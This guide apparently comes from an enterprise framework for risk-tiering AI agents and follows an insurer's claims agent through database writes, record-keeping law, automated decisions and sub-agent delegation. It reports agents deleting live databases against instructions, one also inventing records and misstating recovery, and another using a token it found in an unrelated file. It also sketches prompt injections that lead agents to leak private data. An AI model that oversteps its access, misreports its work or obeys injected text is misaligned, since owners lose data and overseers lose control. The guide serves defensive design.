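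The table is ordered by how easily the insurer can repair the record, which is a poor guide to what happens elsewhere before the repair. Appending the line "claim approved" erases no data, but it may trigger a payment within seconds. The false fault entry would have raised the premium however the agent made it. Keeping the history would have helped the handler see when the value changed and which account changed it.

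Most business databases let an administrator grant the rights to insert, update and delete separately. To allow corrections but keep the history, a developer can withhold the update and delete rights, let the agent insert a new version of an entry, and have the software display the latest one. The history also has to be stored where the agent cannot write, because if the agent's credentials can delete both the record and the log, one bad command can remove both.

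At one of IMDA's degrees of human involvement, the agent needs approval before it writes to a database. At the next, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database. An insurer that chose the second would let every false "at fault" entry through without approval, because changing one field would not count as a critical step. Separating the four operations allows a rule in between. For example, the agent could append freely, need approval to correct fields that other systems use, and have no right to overwrite or delete. The rule should also limit the number of records per command, since a single command can change every row in a table.

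### Agents that deleted production data

The best-known deletion by an agent happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, whose customers write and run software in a browser. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. It had also filled a database with invented people.

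Two cases from 2026 involved cloud hosting. In February, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. That description also covered DataTalks.Club's course platform, so a command meant to remove duplicates removed the platform too. In April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data.

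| Case | Permission held | Missing gate | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write and delete access to the live database | Only an instruction protected the data; test and live databases were not separate | Records on more than 1,200 executives | The platform's rollback worked, although the agent had said it would not |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The owner's cloud credentials | No deletion protection on the database | About two and a half years of course submissions, with the automatic snapshots | Amazon's support staff restored a surviving copy after about a day |
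| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token meant for managing web domains that could also delete storage | The hosting company's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation | The production database and the backups in the same volume | The hosting company later recovered the data |

In all three cases, the agent had far more access than its task required. In the two cloud cases, the command also removed backups that the owner had relied on, so both owners had to depend on their hosting company for recovery. A copy under separate credentials would have made recovery routine.

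These are the owners' accounts of coding agents at small businesses, and a large insurer would not normally let a claims agent delete a database. Someone was also bound to notice these failures because the software stopped working. A false "at fault" entry does not stop the software, so lists of public incidents probably underrepresent wrong entries relative to deletions.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations from its manufacturing procedures by risk. The quality team approved each classification the tool proposed. A periodic review then found that every deviation from one site had been rated medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this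 site did packaging, and it rated events as less serious when it did not find words such as "sterile". Each classification looked plausible to the people approving it, and the pattern appeared only when someone compared several months of results by site. The company needed regular checks of the records as a whole, in addition to human approval of each classification.

### FDA rules on records and signatures

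Some records have their own legal requirements, most of which predate AI agents. A company therefore has to work out from the wording whether an agent may make an entry, who counts as its author and whether a person must review it first.

Part 11 of the US food and drug regulations covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to keep. The current text, in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Neither an agent nor a person may therefore overwrite a record without preserving its history.

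The signature rules are stricter and require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Each signature belongs to one individual, whose identity the company has verified, and nobody else may use it. An agent therefore cannot sign in its own name, and an employee who lets an agent sign with their password would break the rule.

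Part 11 does not mention agents. It limits access to "authorized individuals", which may not cover an agent that has its own account. On the most cautious reading, an agent may enter data on behalf of a named employee who is authorised to do so, with the agent's account visible in the audit trail. Part 11 does not require a person to review each entry before it takes effect.

The FDA's manufacturing rules can require a person to review records that AI agents write. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. The FDA treated the company's failure to review these documents as a violation. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality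 unit must review and clear any output from an agent.

Inspectors had also found that the company sold its drugs without first validating the manufacturing process. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because its AI agent's output had not included it. A reviewer who only checked the agent's documents for mistakes could have missed this omission too.

The letter is weak evidence about the risk from agents in particular, because inspectors also found insects in the factory and drugs that nobody had tested for microbes. Although a warning letter does not create a new rule, this one is good evidence of the FDA's position, and other drug makers can expect inspectors to apply the same reading of the rules to them.

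### Broker-dealers' records

US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep core records such as ledgers for at least six years and business communications for at least three (current text in eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). *Zones and Tiers*, a guide to classifying agents in financial firms from the same framework as the inventory playbook, notes that some firms keep everything for seven or ten years for simplicity. It advises them to record this as their own policy, not as a legal minimum.

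A firm can store these records electronically either in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a full audit trail from which it can recreate the original after a change or deletion. Until 2023, the first was the only option. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2022) that firms often kept unerasable archives only to satisfy the rule. They worked from live systems that changed with every transaction, while the archive was more like a series of snapshots. The investment firm Fidelity commented that examiners typically asked for data from the live systems as well.

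An unerasable archive therefore gives limited protection against an agent's mistakes. The live copy that everyone uses can be wrong even when the archive is intact, and if the agent makes a false entry before the snapshot, the archive will keep that entry for six years.

Rule 17a-4 does not forbid agents to write to a broker-dealer's records. The audit trail must identify the individual who made a change, but only "if applicable", which seems to leave room for changes that no individual made. A firm that relied on this wording and logged nothing more could not tell the agent's changes from those of other software. A firm should therefore log which agent made each change, which model the agent was running and which employee was responsible for it. It must also supply the audit trail with the record, in a reasonably usable electronic format, if a regulator asks, according to the SEC's *Amendments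 to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

The rule does not require human review before an agent writes, but it does require firms to keep approvals of their business communications. If a person approves an agent's email to a client, the firm must keep that approval too. These requirements may change. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* reports that the SEC's spring 2026 agenda included amendments to the books-and-records rule for broker-dealers.

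### Financial reporting and separation of duties

Neither of these rules covers the insurer's claim files, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies if the insurer's shares trade on a US exchange. Section 404 makes management responsible for internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts reliable. Management must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them.

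One false entry worth $6,000 would not worry an auditor. If all 96 false entries in the claim files had the same effect, they would add up to a $576,000 error in one direction. An auditor would also want to know why no control had caught it.

Section 404 does not mention agents or separation of duties, or require a person to approve each entry. Separation of duties means dividing a transaction among several people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. Companies adopt it because it is a standard way to show that their controls work. At the insurer, one employee might enter a repair firm's bank details, a second approve the claim and a third release the payment. An agent with all three permissions would remove this protection, and an attacker could redirect the money by manipulating that agent alone.

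Giving the three tasks to three agents only partly restores the separation. If they use the same model and read the same forged invoice, they may all make the same mistake, and one agent may accept what another has written. The inventory playbook requires three different people to prepare, validate and sign off its register. An insurer could also use an ordinary software rule, such as one that blocks payment to any account whose details changed in the last seven days until someone has phoned the repair firm.

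### The EU's draft Annex 22

The EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines may soon include an annex on AI. The draft, *Annex 22*, comes from the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectors. It states that large language models should not be used in critical applications, which it defines as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

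Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft does not use the word "agent". However, an agent built on a language model is generative AI, so it falls under the same exclusion. Changing a batch record, the account of how a company made one batch of a medicine, would almost certainly affect data integrity. The draft would therefore bar such an agent from writing to batch records, even with human approval. In non-critical work, the agent could write to records as long as qualified staff take responsibility for whether the output is suitable.

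Where the draft allows AI models in critical work, a company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. In some cases the person may have to review every output.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes, so they have nothing to compare the model with. The insurer has not measured this either, so it does not know whether one wrong update in 200 is better or worse than its handlers' error rate. It should measure that rate before it hands over the files.

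Regulators may drop the exclusion of language models. The consultation, which ended in October 2025, drew about 1,300 comments, many opposing a ban on particular technologies. The regulators had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July about safeguards that might make generative AI acceptable. Among other questions, it asked experts whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). The agency planned to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, but Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November.

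| Rule | May an agent write? | Who counts as the author? | Must a person review first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, Part 11 | Not forbidden, but access is for authorised individuals | The individual who signs | Not under Part 11; the FDA's manufacturing rules can require it |
| SEC, Rule 17a-4 | Not forbidden | The firm logs an individual "if applicable" | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Not forbidden | Not defined; management answers for the controls | No, but the controls have to work |
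| Draft Annex 22 | Not in critical applications, if it uses a language model | Not defined; qualified staff answer for the output | Staff must ensure that non-critical output is suitable |

### Write access and the highest tier

*Zones and Tiers* puts an agent in its highest zone if it can access customers' personal data or financial transaction data. This rule is easy to apply, but it puts an agent that only reads claim files in the same zone as one that can erase them. Classifying agents by which of the four operations they can perform is more precise. An agent that can overwrite or delete authoritative records without approval belongs in Tier 3, and so does one that can correct a field on which other systems act automatically, even if the database keeps the old value. An agent that only appends notes can go in a lower tier if no software acts on the notes and it has no other risky powers.

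For the claims agent, the fields that need approval include fault, coverage, bank details and contact details. Suppose these account for 30 of its 160 daily updates, and the other 130 are notes and records of incoming documents. If each check takes three minutes, a handler would need eight hours a day to check all the updates but only an hour and a half to check the 30. Checking the 30 would also have given a handler the chance on 2 March to compare "at fault" with the police report.

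## Deciding customers' cases without human review

Once the claims agent can write to policyholders, pay them and update their files, it can also decide whether a claim succeeds. It carries out that decision with the tools it already has, either by paying the claim or by sending a rejection letter and adding an entry to the file. The insurer never listed the decision as a separate handover because the agent has no separate tool for it. An insurer that reviews only its list of tools could therefore hand over the decision without noticing.

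A handler who approves every payment can catch claims that the agent wrongly accepted, but not claims that it wrongly rejected, because a rejected claim produces no payment to approve.

### Answering a question and deciding a case

An agent decides a customer's case, rather than just answering a question, when it applies a rule and the customer gains or loses something as a result. "Your policy covers burst pipes" is an answer, and "we will not pay for your burst pipe" is a decision. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. A policyholder who hears that damage like hers is usually excluded may never file a claim, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer for a chatbot's answer alone. The safest approach is to treat any statement about the outcome of a particular claim as a decision.

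| Decision | If the agent wrongly says yes | If the agent wrongly says no |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a $40 purchase | The shop loses $40 | The customer loses $40 |
| Insurance claim | The insurer pays for damage it does not cover | The policyholder pays for the repairs or lives with the damage |
| Consumer loan | The lender may not get its money back | The borrower goes without, or pays more elsewhere |
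| Keeping a bank account open | The bank keeps serving a fraudster | The customer cannot receive wages or pay rent |
| Access to care | Someone else waits longer | The patient goes untreated, and money may not repair the harm later |

The organisation bears most of the cost of wrongly approving a case, but wrongful rejections cost the customer instead, so the insurer's expected-loss calculation is misleading for decisions on customers' cases. If the agent wrongly rejects a $6,000 claim and the policyholder does not complain, the insurer's accounts show a $6,000 saving. The insurer should count this as a $6,000 error, just as if it had paid a claim it did not owe.

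### Errors that repeat before anyone sees a pattern

Suppose the agent decides 50 claims a day, paying 40 and rejecting 10. It reads an exclusion for gradual wear too broadly and wrongly rejects two burst-pipe claims a day, each worth $3,000. One in ten of the affected policyholders complains. After 30 days, it has wrongly rejected 60 claims worth $180,000, and the insurer has received six complaints. If six different handlers deal with them, each corrects what looks like an isolated mistake. A human handler who misread the exclusion in the same way but decided a tenth of the claims would have wrongly rejected only six.

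The insurer can find the pattern sooner by recording which clause the agent relied on for each rejection and checking every week whether the agent is using any clause more often. It could also use these records to find and reopen all 60 claims, including those of the 54 people who never complained.

Much simpler software has caused this kind of harm on a national scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and compared it with what they had reported while on benefits. As a result, people who had worked only part of the year appeared to have hidden earnings. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The software applied its rule correctly, so testing it against the policy would have found nothing wrong.

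A language model can also treat people unequally because of details that should not matter, such as a foreign name or poor spelling. An insurer can test for this by submitting pairs of invented claims that differ only in the name or the writing style. People who ask for more may also get more, as happened with discounts in Anthropic's shop.

Comparing real outcomes is harder, because the insurer needs to know claimants' ethnicity or disabilities, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed this restriction in July by amending the EU's AI Act. Developers of high-risk AI systems could already use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use such systems and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary. One stated reason is that biased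 eligibility tools can keep certain groups from using public services.

Customers may also not know whom to appeal to. They cannot tell from a rejection letter signed "the claims team" whether a person looked at the evidence. If their replies go back to the same agent, it is likely to repeat any error, because its model and instructions have not changed. The letter should state the clause and evidence behind the decision and name a person who can overturn it.

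### Testing whether agents follow a policy

The best-known test of whether agents can apply a company's rules is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"). Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated customer service at an online shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 test tasks, and the airline has 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. Each task works as follows:

1. The agent receives the company's written policy and tools for reading and changing its database.
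2. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.
3. The two exchange messages, and the agent looks up records and makes changes until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the only correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If told this, the customer prefers whichever option saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and states both figures. In an airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

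The agents had particular trouble with unusual rules, complicated database lookups and customers who wanted several things at once. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Those scores are from mid-2024 and are a poor guide to how often a current agent fails, but the test method is still in use. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds a telephone company where the customer can also use tools, for example to change a setting during a technical support call. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (October 2026) uses τ²-bench to test agents on telephone, shop and airline tasks.

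A high score would not be enough to justify letting an agent decide claims. Yao and colleagues wrote each task to have only one right outcome, but two experienced claims handlers may reasonably disagree about whether a storm or age caused a roof to fail. Checking the final database also misses some policy violations, so an agent can pass even if it issues a return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

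The design of τ-bench suggests a way to make an agent's task easier. Some of its rules are built into the tools, which return an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Others, such as the airline's baggage allowances, appear only in the written policy, so the agent has to apply them itself. The insurer could likewise have ordinary software check whether a policy was active on the day of the damage and subtract the deductible, so that the agent has fewer rules to apply.

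### Success on every attempt

An average score does not show whether an agent handles the same case the same way each time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the final score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent tries a task ten times and succeeds nine times. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and nine of them contain only successes, so its pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and it would be 100% here. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several versions of some code and keep the one that works, but a policyholder gets only one decision.

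If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If eight policyholders filed identical claims, the agent would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one wrong. *Rollout-Time Intervention* reports results for up to four attempts. This agent would score about 81% over four attempts, so scores are comparable only if they use the same number of attempts (k).

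The independence assumption matters a great deal, as two imaginary agents show.

| Agent | Success on one attempt | Success on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on every kind of claim | 95% | 66% |
| Always right on 19 kinds of claim, always wrong on the twentieth | 95% | 95% |

GPT-4o fell between these extremes. If its 61% success rate had applied equally and independently to every attempt at every shop task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts at a task about 2% of the time. It did so about 25% of the time, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for it and others reliably hard.

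When an agent's errors are scattered, two neighbours with the same storm damage may get different answers. Concentrated errors give everyone with a certain kind of claim the same wrong answer, and a high pass^8 can hide this. They are easier to deal with once the insurer finds them, because it can send that kind of claim to a handler.

### The case for letting agents decide

People are not very consistent either. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues describe a test at an insurance company in which several claims adjusters independently valued the same cases. The median difference between two adjusters was 43% of the average of their two values, as if one had valued a claim at $4,000 and the other at $6,200. For underwriters, who set premiums, it was 55%. Most executives had expected about 10%.

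This is strong evidence of inconsistency, but it does not show how often the adjusters were wrong, because nobody knew the right value. It also gives no reason to assume an agent would be more consistent. The insurer should measure both the agent and its handlers. It could take 200 closed claims, have the agent decide each one eight times, and have several handlers decide each one independently. A senior handler could then judge the disagreements without knowing which answers came from the agent.

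Faster decisions benefit customers as well as the insurer. If handlers take five days to approve a claim and the agent takes ten minutes, a family with a flooded kitchen can use the agent's approval to hire a plumber the same day. Human review of every claim would bring back much of the wait, even for the large majority of customers whose claims are straightforward.

An agent's mistakes can also be easier to correct than a human handler's. If handlers misunderstand a clause, a company may need to retrain dozens of them, and some will return to their old reading. With an agent, the company can correct the instructions once and rerun every past case that involved the clause. This advantage depends on the company keeping the evidence and reasons for each decision, and on someone discovering the mistake.

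### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan qualifies, and a rejected $6,000 insurance claim probably does too, but a refused $40 refund probably does not.

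A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An insurer with policyholders in the EU might rely on the contract exception, but it could struggle to show that automation is necessary and not merely cheaper, because handlers have always decided claims. If the decision uses health data, as many decisions on injury claims do, the contract exception is not enough, and the insurer would need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

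In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid Article 22 because it does not lend, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

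The ruling concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning could also apply to an agent and a handler at the same insurer. If the agent recommends rejecting a claim and the handler almost always agrees within seconds, the recommendation is arguably the decision. The insurer should track how often handlers overturn the agent's recommendations. A rate of two in 1,000 could mean that the agent is very accurate or that the handlers aren't really checking its recommendations, and the insurer would need other evidence to show which.

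Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed loosening it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban on automated decisions. EU member states seemed less willing to change the rule. An early compromise text appeared to remove the Commission's changes, according to the digital-rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until a new law replaces it.

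### Why "high-risk" in the AI Act does not mean Tier 3

The EU's AI Act also has a "high-risk" category, but defines it differently from Tier 3. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online summary of the law, sets out four levels of risk. High-risk, the second-highest, covers certain safety components and products, along with sensitive uses such as exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex III of the Act gives the full list of these uses. A system's classification depends on the use its provider intends, not on the tools it has.

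According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, a listed use stays high-risk even when humans are involved, because their involvement does not change the system's purpose. For example, a credit-scoring tool is high-risk even if a loan officer makes every decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk classification.

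A provider can claim an exemption if a system only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. Human involvement can help to show that the task is that limited. The Commission reads these conditions narrowly, and the exemption is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Its examples for public benefits show where the line falls:

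| What the system does for a benefits case handler | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends granting or refusing the benefit | Yes |
| Flags applications for a fraud investigation by a person | Yes |
| Answers legal questions about the applicant's case | Yes |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt, if the handler checks the information |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt, if the handler reviews the relevant information |

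A company cannot avoid the category by dividing the work among several agents. If their combined output materially influences a decision in a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system, and an exemption for one part no longer applies.

The list leaves out much of what an enterprise would put in Tier 3. It covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not car or home insurance. A rejected health insurance claim can harm a patient who needs an operation as much as being refused a policy, but the guidelines exclude systems that check whether a claim is valid or calculate how much to pay. The Commission acknowledges that claims handling might affect how much a customer benefits from the insurance, but considers it distinct from assessing risk or setting a price.

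The guidelines also exclude systems that handle complaints about loan or insurance decisions, as long as they do not evaluate creditworthiness themselves. A bank that uses a high-risk system to refuse a loan could therefore answer the customer's complaint with a system that is not listed as high-risk.

The following table compares the three approaches for agents that decide cases without human review. The Article 22 entries depend on how seriously the decision affects the person.

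| Decision | Enterprise tier | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act high-risk, under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 shop refund | Depends on the agent's limits | Probably not | No |
| Car or home insurance claim | Tier 3 | Probably | No |
| Health insurance claim | Tier 3 | Probably | No |
| Consumer loan | Tier 3 | Yes | Yes, if the agent assesses creditworthiness |
| Closing a bank account | Tier 3 | Probably | Only if the agent also assesses creditworthiness |
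| Home-care hours from a local authority | Tier 3 | Probably | Yes |

If an organisation added a human gate, it might move the agent to a lower tier, and Article 22 would no longer apply provided the review was genuine, but the AI Act classification would stay the same. Conversely, in ARC, the highest-score framework, Liu and colleagues treat credit and underwriting decisions as an additional factor that affects which controls they recommend but not the tier. A company therefore has to assess both the tier and the legal position, since neither result predicts the other.

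### When the high-risk rules apply

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The draft's treatment of insurance claims could therefore still change.

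The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives lenders some incentive to launch credit agents before that date. The exemption may not last, because companies often replace the model behind an agent, and a regulator could well consider that a significant change.

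### Reviewing refusals instead of every decision

Customers lose money when a claim is wrongly refused, so the insurer could let the agent approve claims but require a person to review every full or partial refusal. If a review takes 15 minutes, checking all 50 daily decisions would take 12.5 hours. Suppose the agent pays less than the policyholder claimed in five of the 40 approved cases. Checking those five and the 10 rejections would take under four hours, and most policyholders would still get their money the same day.

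This arrangement makes the agent a better target for dishonest claimants, because they only have to persuade it to get paid, so the insurer would still need its daily payment limit and a regular check of approved claims. The handler should also look at the evidence before seeing the agent's recommendation, to reduce automation bias. An agent that keeps asking for more documents can make a claimant give up without ever refusing the claim, so a claim that stays open too long should also go to a handler.

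An agent that can refuse, reduce or end something a customer depends on, without human review, belongs in Tier 3 even if it cannot move money. A shop's agent can reasonably go in a lower tier if it grants refunds of up to $40, within a daily limit, and passes every refusal to an employee.

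## Delegating work to sub-agents

The insurer might try to lower the claims agent's tier by splitting it into three agents, one to read the files, one to send the letters and one to make the payments. No single agent would then hold all the powers that put the original in Tier 3. IMDA points out that such designs usefully let an organisation set each agent's tools and permissions separately. But the agents still have to work together on every claim, and if one can get another to act, the group can still do everything the original agent could.

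### What one agent passes to another

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent, its parent, calls or creates to do part of a task. The parent uses it like any other tool and receives its result as text. The sub-agent may be a permanent service that many agents use, or the parent may create it for one job and then discard it.

IMDA describes three common ways to arrange agents. They can work in a sequence, where each agent's output is the next one's input. A supervisor can call specialised agents when it needs them. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. In the insurer's design, the supervisor is a coordinator agent that reads incoming letters and calls a file agent, a mail agent and a payment agent.

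Each hand-off can pass on three things:

- **The task.** The coordinator describes the job in its own words and may lose a detail. If "rain came in after the storm tore off the tiles" becomes "water damage", the next agent may apply the wrong clause.
- **The context.** This includes letters, file extracts and earlier results. IMDA warns that sharing it makes it likelier that sensitive data ends up in a log, with a less secure agent or in the hands of an attacker.
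- **The credentials.** The sub-agent may use its own, borrow its parent's or receive new ones for this task.

A sub-agent's result can also carry instructions from outside to the coordinator. If the mail agent summarises a repair firm's reply, an instruction hidden in the reply can reach the coordinator through the summary, even though the coordinator never read the email itself.

### Two agents that can leak data together

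ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. Liu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that one high-risk agent can easily affect the others, and they leave a fuller treatment of multi-agent systems to future work. The rule is a sensible minimum, but it can miss a danger that arises only when two agents work together.

Suppose the file agent can read the insurer's confidential notes on how much it would pay to settle disputed claims, but cannot contact anyone outside the company. The mail agent exchanges emails with claimants and their lawyers but cannot open the notes. If the mail agent can query the file agent, a hidden instruction in a lawyer's email could make it request the settlement limit and include it in its reply to the lawyer.

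| | File agent | Mail agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads untrusted content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can reach private data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can write to outsiders | No | Yes | Yes |
| ARC, lenient scoring | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| ARC, strict scoring | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden without supervision |

The ARC result depends on how an assessor scores the mail agent. A lenient assessor could argue that a filter on outgoing mail makes it a "controlled" output and that a second email can partly correct the first, which gives scores of 2. The pair then stays in Tier 2, even if the assessor takes the higher of the two agents' scores on every dimension, because no dimension covers the combination of access to private data and the ability to send it outside the company.

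A strict assessor would give the mail agent a 3 for its external paths, and probably another 3 for sending messages that nobody can take back. That seems the better reading of the rubric, and it puts the pair in Tier 3. But the mail agent would be in Tier 3 on its own, so connecting it to the file agent would not change the result, and the tier still does not reflect what the connection adds.

OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities in combination as well as alone. Its two examples are the same pairing of sensitive data with external sending, and a shell (a tool that runs commands on a computer) paired with unrestricted network access.

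### Scoring the group's combined powers

A better procedure treats everything the agents can do together as if one agent could do it:

1. Start with the agent that receives the task. List every agent it can call or create, then every agent those can call or create, until the list stops growing. Include other companies' agents, and any agent that reads a memory or folder to which the group writes.
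2. Write down what each agent's credentials allow, whatever its instructions say.
3. Cross out a power only if a human gate or ordinary software blocks it.
4. Combine the remaining powers into one list, and add up the spending limits.
5. Mark where outsiders' text enters, and follow where it can go. IMDA recommends a method for this called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data moves through a system.
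6. Score the combined list as a single agent.

Limits on individual agents can add up to a much larger total. If a coordinator can call three payment agents and each may pay out $50,000 a day, the group can pay out $150,000 a day. If the coordinator can create payment agents at will, there is no daily limit unless it applies to the bank account instead of to each agent.

The procedure should count what a caller can make the sub-agent do, which may be much less than the sub-agent can do for someone else. Counting everything the sub-agent can do would put nearly every agent in Tier 3 at a company where all agents can call the same mail service. If that service will send whatever another agent requests, then every agent does have the power to write to outsiders. But an agent that can only request an appointment reminder gains only the power to send appointment reminders.

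### Narrowing authority at each hand-off

The insurer can therefore lower the group's tier and keep the sub-agents by restricting what each one accepts from the coordinator, as long as software outside the model enforces the restriction.

| Agent | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Reads letters; can ask the others for anything | Reads letters; can make only the requests below |
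| File agent | Searches every claim file | Opens the file for the current claim and returns named fields |
| Mail agent | Sends free text to any address | Sends fixed templates to the contact on record |
| Payment agent | Pays up to $5,000 to any account | Prepares a payment for a handler to release |
| Group | Can leak any file and pay anyone: Tier 3 | Can request documents and prepare payments: a lower tier is defensible |

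The lower tier also requires that no agent in the group can change bank or contact details, and that no template refuses a claim.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to narrow an agent's authority. Task scoping limits what the agent may do, for example to drafting a financial report. Resource scoping limits the data and tools it may use. The paper recommends resource scoping as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only but has trouble judging whether an action belongs to a loosely described task. Resource limits also hold even if someone tricks the model.

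South and colleagues suggest that people could still write limits in plain language, such as "the project folders, but nothing financial". A model would translate these into formal permissions, and the user would check the result before it took effect. That check matters because South and colleagues left the reliability of the translation to future work.

Narrowing the mail agent's role means it can no longer answer unusual questions, so a handler has to. The drug maker MSD accepts a similar limitation with other companies' agents. According to IMDA, MSD confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own product by default, because nobody may have exhaustively tested how they act across several platforms.

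### The confused deputy

Splitting up an agent can also create a new weakness called a confused deputy. This is a program that has more authority than its caller and uses it for the caller without checking whether the caller was entitled to ask. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to the folder containing a company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user, who had no right to change the billing file, gave that file's name, and the compiler overwrote it.

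The insurer's file agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the coordinator has no access to medical reports, but a hidden instruction in a letter makes it request another policyholder's report from the file agent. The file agent has permission to open the report, and the access checks test only for that permission, so the database releases it.

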